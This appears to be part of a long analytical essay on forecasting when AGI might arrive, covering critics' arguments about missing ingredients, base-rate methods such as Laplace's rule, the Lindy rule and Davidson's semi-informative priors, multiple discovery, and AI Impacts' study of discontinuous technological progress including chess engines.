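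Fortune (2025) set this result beside LeCun's statement that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs, and said that a majority of academics seemed to back him. But the question covered all current approaches, not just LLMs. It also left unclear whether the reasoning training that companies had introduced a few months earlier counted as scaling or as a new approach. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 from more compute and better algorithms could honestly have answered "unlikely". The result supports the claim that AI needs new ideas, but it isn't evidence about when those ideas will come.

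Respondents also chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on physically embodied AI, so the 76% may describe fewer than 475 people. In a result that bears on Marcus's argument, 61.8% said human-level reasoning would need at least half of its methods to be symbolic. Answers varied widely, though, with 24.8% saying three-quarters or more and 38.2% saying a quarter or less. If these percentages cover only the people who answered the questions on reasoning, the 61.8% is about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample.

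The sample is also a poor guide to what company researchers think, and most respondents answered before most of the progress made since. The survey is still useful evidence that, in early 2025, three-quarters of a group who mostly worked on AI did not believe the approach of the time was enough.

### Two limits that did not hold

In 2022 LeCun gave an example of something he thought an LLM could never learn: when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered a question about it correctly.

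LeCun's prediction was clearly wrong. OpenAI had not yet begun training models to reason at length, so GPT-4's answer came from roughly the method he was criticising, a larger network trained on more text with some human feedback. Text evidently contains enough indirect evidence about objects for a model to learn facts that writers seldom spell out. GPT-4's training data might have included discussion of his remark, but later models handle many variations on it. The error counts for less against his present position, because a system can describe what happens to a cup on a moving table and still be unable to clear the table.

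Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that scaled-up GPT models would level off at about the ability GPT-4 later showed. AI has gone far beyond that, but not by scaling alone. For example, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly can't, even with half an hour on Google. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 70%, level with the experts. OpenAI made o1 by taking an existing model and rewarding it for chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers.

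The closest thing to a test of the old recipe was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after scaling up training on text without adding reasoning training. It improved on GPT-4, but smaller reasoning models were clearly better at mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky may therefore have been partly right about the recipe and wrong about what would follow. OpenAI found a way to extend the trend about 18 months after GPT-4, and a forecaster who had extended the curve in 2023 would have done well without knowing the new method. This is the pattern Mark Xu described, in which new methods extend the range over which compute helps. This success is some evidence that new methods will extend the trend again, but the idea behind reasoning training was fairly close to what researchers already knew.

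LeCun and Yudkowsky both mistook a weakness of the systems of their day for a limit of the whole approach. Earlier critics made the same mistake with GPT-2, which could not reason or show common sense. Within a few years its successors had overcome many of its failings. Critics who now point to a particular task that AI can't do should expect that it will, probably soon. The claims that have survived are about how systems learn, and those are harder to check against any single task.

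### Gaps that still show

The clearest remaining gap in late 2026 is *continual learning*. Developers normally fix an LLM's parameters when training ends. The model can use information in its context and keep notes, but it doesn't get permanently better at a job by doing it, as a new employee would. Sutskever thinks the term AGI has led people to overlook the importance of continual learning. He points out that no person knows how to do every job, and that people manage because they can learn. He pictures a powerful AI as something like a very bright 15-year-old who learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

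In 2025 the AAAI panel listed long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world among the weaknesses of current systems, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Progress has been uneven. If long tasks are a test of planning, the growth of METR's time horizons means that this gap has shrunk greatly. Continual learning and memory were still on Hassabis's list of unsolved problems in April 2026, and LeCun was still arguing in September that current systems deal poorly with the physical world.

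METR's trials with open-ended tasks suggest that judgement also remains weak. Naam's company data fit Sutskever's observation that models do better on tests than at work, although success rates on real tasks at OpenAI have been rising too. Benson-Tilsen's claim about novelty is now somewhat less well supported. In 2025 Demski reported that LLMs explained category theory, a branch of mathematics, faultlessly until he asked them to apply it in a slightly unfamiliar way. He also found that their attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a logical error, which newer versions only made harder to spot. Models have since become far better at original proofs. But computers can check answers in mathematics, so this progress may not carry over to fields that have no clear test of whether an idea is right.

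### Closing the gaps one at a time

Demski, who according to Benson-Tilsen put about even odds on rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029, agreed with many of these criticisms in their dialogue but replied that developers keep removing such limits. He first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. He reasoned that GPT-2 wrote roughly like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school student and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so the next steps should surpass the best people. Benson-Tilsen answered that this would be no coincidence, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote and their ability might well level off within the human range. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had written it.

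He then pointed out that the training methods had already changed twice. A model trained only to predict text can at best match what people can write. From 2022 developers also trained models on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, since people can often judge work they couldn't have produced. From 2024 they trained models on problems with checkable answers, which removes the need for a human judge when a program can check the answer. Neither change required developers to abandon LLMs.

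He had two pieces of evidence that the need for huge amounts of data isn't permanent either. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers try to train models on about as much language as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same data, these models have matched GPT-2's command of language. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so part of the gap between models and people might come from size alone. If so, compute would supply what Benson-Tilsen says it can't. But a child who has heard that much language understands far more than GPT-2 did.

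Another participant compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. Someone names a limit, Demski names a fix, and there is always another limit nobody has thought of. Demski answered that researchers trying to make AI more capable can keep trying, because a failed attempt only delays them, whereas one failure to control a superintelligent system could leave no chance to try again. He is right that unlimited attempts make eventual success likely, but a forecast also has to estimate how long success will take.

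If every gap has to close, the number of gaps matters a great deal. If each has an independent 80% chance of closing within five years, the chance that all of them do is about 51% with three gaps and 11% with ten. But the gaps may not be independent. Sutskever and Patel both suspected that some have a common cause, and one advance in generalisation might reduce the need for data, make continual learning easier and improve judgement. In that case, arrival depends mostly on when that advance comes. Demski adds that AI might not need to close every gap if it can help researchers close the rest.

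### Testing the claims in advance

The table lists a result that would count against each claim. Chollet proposed the test for his own claim, and the other entries follow from the arguments above.

| Critic | Missing ingredient | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A model of the physical world | A system built on an LLM learns unfamiliar physical tasks with about as much practice as a person needs |
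| Marcus | Symbolic methods | A neural network without outside tools reasons reliably about problems unlike its training data |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Nobody can invent a task that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard |
| Sutskever | Generalisation | A model learns a new job from explanation and brief practice, as an employee does |
| Byrnes | A brain-like learning algorithm | LLMs build a new field of knowledge with no human examples to follow |
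| Benson-Tilsen | Forming ideas originarily | A model forms a useful concept that was absent from its training data |

Chollet's test is the most practical, since researchers can keep designing new puzzles and see how long AI takes to solve them. Robots that use LLMs, which companies are already building, could disprove a claim like LeCun's before anyone builds AGI. Marcus's claim is hard to test on commercial systems because they rely on tools. At the end of 2024 he listed ten achievements for a bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, among them mastering almost any new video game within hours and making a Nobel-class discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The bet tests Marcus's doubts about the speed of progress rather than his view of what is missing.

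Testing whether a model can form an idea of its own requires keeping that idea out of its training data. Researchers could train a model only on text from before some discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. An earlier cut-off leaves less text to train on, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data. In an experiment Demski cites, researchers trained LLMs on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write code for it. This took inference rather than copying, but the models had seen many similar programs, so they may have recognised the function more than invented it.

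Most of these results would arrive only when the question was nearly settled. Researchers can get earlier evidence by measuring a gap at several model sizes while keeping the method the same. If the number of examples a model needs to learn a new skill falls steadily as the model grows, a forecaster can extend that trend to estimate when the gap will close. If the number barely changes over several orders of magnitude of compute, the critics have a much stronger case that something else is missing. Companies that train models at every size could publish such measurements, but Sutskever, who says he has ideas about the missing principle, told Patel that circumstances make it hard to discuss those ideas in detail.

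## Treating breakthroughs as random events with an estimable rate

Physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but they can predict very accurately what share of a large sample will decay in a year. Some forecasters think about discoveries in a similar way. Even if Popper was right that nobody can know a discovery before making it, a forecaster might still estimate its *hazard rate*, the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already.

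If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, then:

chance within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If AGI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 26%, rising to 50% after about 23 years. Physicists measure the rate *h* for radioactive decay by counting decays. Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters have to infer its rate from the years without success or from the timing of other discoveries.

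### Inferring a rate from years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a chance from a record in which only one outcome has ever occurred. Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that before anyone tried, every value from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. After *N* years without success, Laplace's rule gives:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (*N* + 2)

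Most accounts date the start of AI research to 1956, which makes 70 years without AGI by 2026. The chance for the next year is therefore 1 in 72, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more years without AGI is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 12%. Each further year without AGI lowers the yearly chance slightly, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% only after 71 more years.

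The *Lindy rule* says that a thing that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Someone who knows only how long a wait has lasted has no reason to think that it is nearer its start than its end. If the present is equally likely to be any point in the wait, there is an even chance that more than half of it is over. In general, after *T* years:

chance of waiting more than *x* further years = *T* ÷ (*T* + *x*)

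The median further wait is *T*, with a 25% chance that it ends within a third of *T*. Laplace's rule gives the same formula with *N* + 1 in place of *T*, so the result depends almost entirely on which event a forecaster starts counting from.

| Counting from | Years elapsed by 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of AI research, 1956 | 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 630 years |
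| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Reasoning training, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |

The top row is a forecast of AGI itself, and each other row is a forecast of the next advance as important as the one named in that row. The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's LLMs.

### When AGI requires several discoveries

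The date of a single discovery with an average wait of 40 years is almost impossible to predict, because at a constant hazard rate the standard deviation of the wait is also 40 years. If AGI instead requires four discoveries in sequence, each with an average wait of ten years, the total wait still averages 40 years, but its standard deviation falls to 20. With sixteen discoveries averaging two and a half years each, it falls to 10. For discoveries made in sequence at equal rates, the standard deviation as a fraction of the average total wait is one divided by the square root of the number of discoveries. This is why trend forecasters can expect many small discoveries to add up to steady growth even though each one is random.

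The spread shrinks more slowly relative to the average if researchers can look for all the discoveries at once, so that arrival depends on the last one found. Four discoveries with an average wait of ten years each would then take 21 years on average, with a standard deviation of 12 years, or 57% of the average, compared with 50% when they come in sequence.

Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that affects every discovery. If a forecaster doesn't know whether the typical wait is two years or five, sixteen discoveries in sequence take either 32 years or 80, and adding more discoveries leaves the same 2.5-fold gap.

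### Davidson's estimate from outside the field

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research effort and compute had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what chance of AGI by 2036 this person should give. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

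He started from Laplace's rule, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and found two faults in it. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. Its results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. The ten-year chance rises to 99% if each attempt lasts a month and falls to 83% if each lasts two years.

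Davidson's more general version has four inputs:

- the *first-trial probability*, or the chance that the first attempt succeeds
- the number of *virtual successes*, which sets how quickly failure lowers the estimate
- the date from which to count failures
- the definition of a *trial*, or one attempt

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/*N* and the number of virtual successes is *v*, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson chose *v* by asking which changes in the estimate seemed reasonable. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 and then sees 100 failures would drop to 1 in 1,100 if *v* is 0.1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10. He found the first drop too large and the second too small, and preferred a *v* of 1, which gives 1 in 200.

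The first-trial probability matters most, and he estimated it by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years, and adjusted for having picked successes. This gave him a conservative estimate of 1 in 300 a year and an optimistic one of 1 in 50. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though he doubted that they resemble AGI. He also reasoned that AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than a development of similar impact of any kind, which put its probability below 1 in 130. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, and called all these arguments fairly weak.

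If each calendar year since 1956 counts as one trial and the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1 in 300, the failures through 2020 lower it only to 1 in 364. That gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Updated to 2026, the same starting chance gives 0.27% for the next year and 2.6% for the next ten, about a fifth of the figures from Laplace's rule. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

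### Allowing for growing effort

Counting each calendar year as one trial treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2020. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. If that total grows by the same percentage each year, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

He assumed that a typical research field grows 4.3% a year, based on American research from 1930 to 2014, and that AI research grows 11% a year, based on counts of published papers. At those rates, AI gets about 10.5 trials a year and a typical field about 4.2. The extra trials raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%.

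Davidson made a similar calculation with the compute used in the largest training run. To set the value of a compute trial, he used a 44-fold fall in the compute needed for image recognition, which Cotra also used. That is about five and a half halvings, in a period when total researcher-years roughly doubled, so one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute. This gave a probability of about 10% by 2036. He raised it to 15%, mostly by giving half the weight to a much later starting date for the count.

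His final estimate combined all three definitions, with 30% of the initial weight on each and 10% on AGI being impossible. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

Davidson deliberately left out any judgement of how close researchers were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his figures for the next few years too high, because the best systems fell so far short. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low, because the method ignores that AI can now finish tasks that take people a week. He intended the result as a starting point that other evidence could change, and his 2023 compute-based model gave a median of 2043.

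A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless, arguing that AGI research has no clear "first trial" and that assigning one a probability makes no sense. Davidson's best defence is that the details of the trials matter less than they seem to. He also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in order. These gave AGI much lower chances at first, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for there being only one. This defence doesn't cover the first-trial probability, which Davidson found to matter more than any other input.

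### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

Davidson estimated the chance of AGI itself, while Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies the Lindy rule to the discovery of the new paradigm that AGI might need. Scott Alexander wrote it in response to people who say that AGI must be far away because LLMs can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He thought that even if they were right about LLMs, it didn't follow that AGI was far away.

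He listed the landmarks that led to today's systems: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024. He then asked how far back researchers would have to go to find the point where the path to AGI branches off. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects LLMs, so he is waiting for an advance about as large as the transformer, which is nine years old. Someone who thinks the field went wrong earlier is waiting for another advance on the scale of deep learning, which is 16 years old.

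The Lindy rule gives a 25% chance of the first within three years and of the second within five. Alexander pointed out that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI predict it on about the same timescale. Cotra, by contrast, allowed for the possibility that 2020 methods would fail, but in that case gave breakthroughs a hazard rate of zero for the rest of this century.

He also argued that a new paradigm might not interrupt the trend. Like Mark Xu, he thought new methods mainly take over where extra compute stops improving the old ones. He expected a stall in LLMs to cause a few months of confusion while companies tried the ideas they already had, after which scaling would continue from where it had stopped. If so, extrapolating LLM progress would give roughly the right date even if LLMs never reach AGI.

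### Choosing the landmarks

The results depend heavily on which events count as landmarks. If reasoning training in 2024 was as large an advance as the missing one, the same rule gives a 25% chance of the next one within eight months. In 1976, when networks with several layers were nine years old, the rule would have given a 25% chance of another such landmark by 1979 and 50% by 1985. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. The rule gave about a 21% chance of a wait that long, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that a landmark can arrive decades after the date by which the rule gives it a 25% chance.

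His list also contains enough dates to estimate a rate directly. Five landmarks since 1956 average one every 14 years. If that rate is constant, there is a 25% chance of another within four years and a 50% chance within ten, close to his figures. If only the three largest count (networks with several layers, deep learning and the transformer), the rate is one every 23 years, and the chance reaches 25% after about seven years and 50% after about 16.

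The gaps between the landmarks since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Progress may have sped up, or recent advances may look larger now than they will in 30 years. For example, Alexander's list leaves out backpropagation, the method popularised in the 1980s for working out how to adjust each parameter in a network.

The next large advance also might not be the one that AGI requires. Deep learning and the transformer were both large advances, but neither was enough by itself. If the next one has a 50% chance of supplying what is missing, the 25% falls to about 13%.

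### Whether the Lindy rule applies

The rule suits someone who knows only how long a wait has lasted, but people know more than that about AI research. The next wait would be longer if the easiest discoveries have already been made. Alexander considered this and answered that research fields usually grow, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant. Davidson cites similar evidence that technology advanced at a roughly steady rate during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Alexander thought AI would do better than a steady rate because its number of researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems may soon do research themselves. But the same evidence implies that advances would slow if the number of researchers stopped growing.

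A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, questioned the assumption that the present is a random moment in the wait for AGI. Far more people ask about AI timing now than in 1960. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks will ask during the last doubling. At the 11% annual growth Davidson used, a doubling takes less than seven years. But the argument deserves little weight, because it would have given an equally short wait in any earlier decade when the field grew that fast.

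Alexander's two arguments are also in tension. He wrote that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, researchers are putting less effort into finding one than the size of the field suggests, and the yearly chance of a breakthrough may be lower now than the past record implies. That chance would rise once progress stalled, which supports his point about a quick recovery but weakens the case for a 25% chance within three years.

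### From an idea to its use at scale

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Adding a similar delay would turn Alexander's three to five years into eight to ten. Alexander replied that developers spent most of those five years building up compute. Since they now have it, he argued, they could quickly train a new kind of system at the scale of the human brain.

The quick success of reasoning training supports his view, but developers added it to LLMs they already had. A method that replaced LLMs might need different data, software or chips, and even with plenty of compute, developers would still need time to make an unfamiliar method work reliably.

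Commercial incentives could also cause delay. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the obstacle to continual learning is more economic than technical. A company that releases a new model every few months gains little from one that learns on the job, and each customer would need a separate copy that lost what it had learned at the next upgrade. Another reader, following Byrnes, replied that a system trained by imitation cannot become a continual learner afterwards, and that such a learner has to learn continually from the start. If so, companies could not simply add the ability when they wanted it.

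### Whether discoveries ripen

A hazard rate makes more sense if discoveries depend on general conditions than if each has to wait for one exceptional person. The best-known evidence that they depend on general conditions is that several people often make the same discovery independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 examples. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know them in advance. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

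The sociologist Robert Merton took this further in 1961, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries with a single author are the ones that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He also noted that people had been independently rediscovering this idea itself for well over a century.

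Lists of examples can't show how common such cases are. The economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that could in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone else had already published the result they were working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance that someone else finds an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years is 54% to 67%.

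Isolated groups of scientists miss each other's discoveries. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, he found that they had done a lot of work on such problems.

Important discoveries are different because more people look for them. Clancy calculated that if the chance were 10% a year instead, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years would fall to 12%. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases more than one person or team had described or tried to build the invention, and in 72 more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Those rates are far higher than Clancy's. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*,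 by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, makes a much stronger claim, that almost all significant technologies have independent, nearly simultaneous inventors.

The missing idea for AGI would clearly be important, and thousands of people are looking for something like it, so its discovery probably doesn't depend on any one person. Clancy worries mainly about ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people pursue them. The transformer was partly such an idea, since its inventors presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate text.

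Potter also estimated how long each invention had been possible before somebody made it. (Roughly) Daily, a blog that quotes his results, reports that 75% of the 60 inventions after 1900 were made within ten years of becoming possible, and all of them within 50. If the idea behind AGI is already possible, this suggests that the wait will be short. There are exceptions, such as the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Its components existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. The list also makes waits look shorter than they are because it stops in 1970. An invention that became possible in 1960 appears on it only if somebody made it within ten years.

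These studies measure the wait after an invention becomes possible, a point historians can identify only because they know what the invention was. Nobody knows whether the idea needed for AGI is possible yet. If it depends on a discovery that hasn't been made, forecasters have to add the wait for that discovery, and they can't estimate that wait by counting multiple inventions.

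## How often progress has jumped, in AI and in earlier technologies

A good estimate of when a discovery will come doesn't tell us how much will change when it does. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but no aeroplane crossed the Atlantic faster than an ocean liner until 1919. People who expect AGI to come from a breakthrough often expect AI ability to jump when it happens. The history of technology gives some idea of how common such jumps are.

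### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts looked for past cases of discontinuous progress, meaning advances well above an extrapolation of earlier progress. Its researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and the public. They offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover. For each candidate, they chose one or more measures on which it might stand out, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and gathered the historical figures.

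They expressed the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. For a measure that had been growing in a straight line:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly growth − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it is. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. The investigation ignored jumps of less than ten years, called those of 100 years or more "large", and called a jump "robust" if it clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

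*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

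Two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years' progress. AlexNet's success in image recognition in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier results.

### Three kinds of jump

Flight and nuclear weapons, the two surprises that Yudkowsky cites, differ greatly on this measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They relied on a newly discovered physical process, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material. Nuclear weapons are the closest historical parallel to what many proponents of the breakthrough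 account expect from AGI.

Aeroplanes produced no large jump when they were invented in 1903, but they did in 1919, when Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. On AI Impacts' measure of how fast a military payload could cross the ocean, this was worth 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count on this measure until they had a range of about 1,600 miles, so 16 years of gradual improvement registered at once. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956.

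The intercontinental missile of 1957, a jump worth about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate, followed the same pattern. A missile needs enormous speed to reach another continent. Grace thinks that anyone watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have forecast the jump. A trend can therefore predict when a sudden leap will come, if someone is tracking the right quantity.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are a third case. For decades, researchers slowly raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out going above about 30 kelvin (30°C above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. This was the discovery that surprised physicists, but it raised the record by only as much as 26 years of progress at the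 earlier rate. A related material found the next year worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before.

Changes of pace like this were common. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump, though she warned that this was a quick observation. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect fast progress afterwards.

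### How the choice of cases affects the count

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats this share as an upper bound on how common they are. The bound is rough, because AI Impacts covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

The frequency of jumps also depends on whether one counts by time or by amount of progress. Each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which implies a chance of about 1% in any given decade, but many of those years are ancient ones with sparse data. By amount, about 14% of all progress came in large, robust jumps. The 14% figure is more relevant to AGI, because developers are trying to make a great deal of progress and the question is how much of it will come in one step.

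The choice of measure matters even more. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. For example, AI Impacts credits the first transatlantic telegraph with a 2,085-year jump in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Similarly, the first nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

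Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the shape assumed for the past trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve fitted to warships of the period, which were growing faster than exponentially. Similarly, the AI Futures Project argues that AI time horizons may grow faster than exponentially, so an advance that looks like a jump from an exponential trend may lie on a faster-growing curve.

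A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to people who explain away the suddenness of nuclear weapons by choosing a time window and measure that fit their story. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to choosing energy per kilogram to make the bomb look as sudden as possible. General ability at useful work is closer to overall performance than to a side feature, which is some reason to expect fewer jumps in it. A jump would be unremarkable on a narrow benchmark that few people have tried to improve.

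### Whether AGI is a special case

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the reasons for expecting a large jump and finds none of them convincing, though it leaves the question open. Several of these reasons are relevant to the breakthrough account.

Human evolution is one possible example of a jump. People are vastly more successful than other apes, yet their lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards, so a small change in brains may have had an enormous effect. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering. Developers who aim directly at such abilities would probably build many systems somewhat worse than a human before matching one. It also isn't clear how much of human success comes from individual intelligence and how much from language, which lets a group accumulate what its members learn.

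Another argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, as Byrnes believes. If so, its discovery might produce most of the gain at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It would change its mind given evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions cause jumps more often than others.

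A company could run huge numbers of copies as soon as one AGI existed, which people also cite as a reason to expect a jump. Copying would only magnify a jump that had already happened for some other reason, because companies can copy all software cheaply and each new program normally replaces one that is only slightly worse.

The last argument is that AI's skills are uneven, so by the time a system matches people at every part of a job and can take over the whole job, it will be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts thinks companies rarely have to replace a worker all at once, since a partly capable system can help the person who does the rest.

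The Atlantic flights support this last argument more than AI Impacts allows. An aeroplane that could fly only halfway across the ocean couldn't shorten a crossing, so its speed didn't matter until it could fly the whole way. Whether AGI resembles that case depends on how useful nearly complete systems are. Companies already pay a great deal for AI that can do part of a programmer's work, which means much of the benefit is arriving before the threshold. The benefit could still jump in jobs where paying a person to check the AI's work costs as much as paying a person to do it.

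AI Impacts also relied on a low base rate, drawn from about five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress. The completed study found 15 robust jumps, or 63 events including doubtful cases. Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The low base rate is therefore still an argument against a jump at AGI, but a weaker one.

### Chess

Chess has the longest consistent record of any AI task, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has been playing programs against each other and publishing their ratings since the 1980s. AI Impacts illustrates a jump with one from this record in 2007, equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. Its later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates a jump to 2008 and puts it at four years of progress. These are probably the same jump.

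Part of that jump came from the test, because the association introduced faster computers at the same time as a new program, Rybka 3, took first place. Other rating lists that kept their old computers recorded a smaller but still large rise, so part of the improvement was real. *The new chess world champion* (2014) credits much of it to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who used test games to tune how the program scored positions. Even the most noticeable jump in the record came from careful adjustment rather than a new concept.

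Deep Blue famously beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but computer chess ratings on the Swedish list rose smoothly through that year. The event that people outside the field noticed was a steady trend crossing a threshold.

Christiano's comparison of the 1995 champion with a modern program helps explain why the climb stayed smooth. Hardware did more than software to make the 1995 standard of play cheap to reach, but reaching the 2015 standard required better software.

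*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a test that Christiano had asked for. The experimenter first tried Rebel, a line of programs that had won the world championship in 1992, but it lost all 1,000 games to modern Stockfish, so he could not measure the gap in strength. He then compared two versions of Stockfish and found that the 2013 version needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, whereas a good desktop processor had become only eight times faster. From these tests, which used only very fast games, he concluded that software accounted for 50% to 70% of the gain in playing strength over those eight years.

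The reverse experiment puts modern software on old computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, rated about 3,400, would have played at about 3,000 with the processing power of a 1997 home computer. It would have matched Kasparov on a processor available in 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997. Computers were therefore powerful enough for chess years before programmers had the ideas, and Byrnes says AGI is in the same position today. The ideas still didn't cause a jump in playing strength, because programmers found them one at a time and each new program was a little better than the last.

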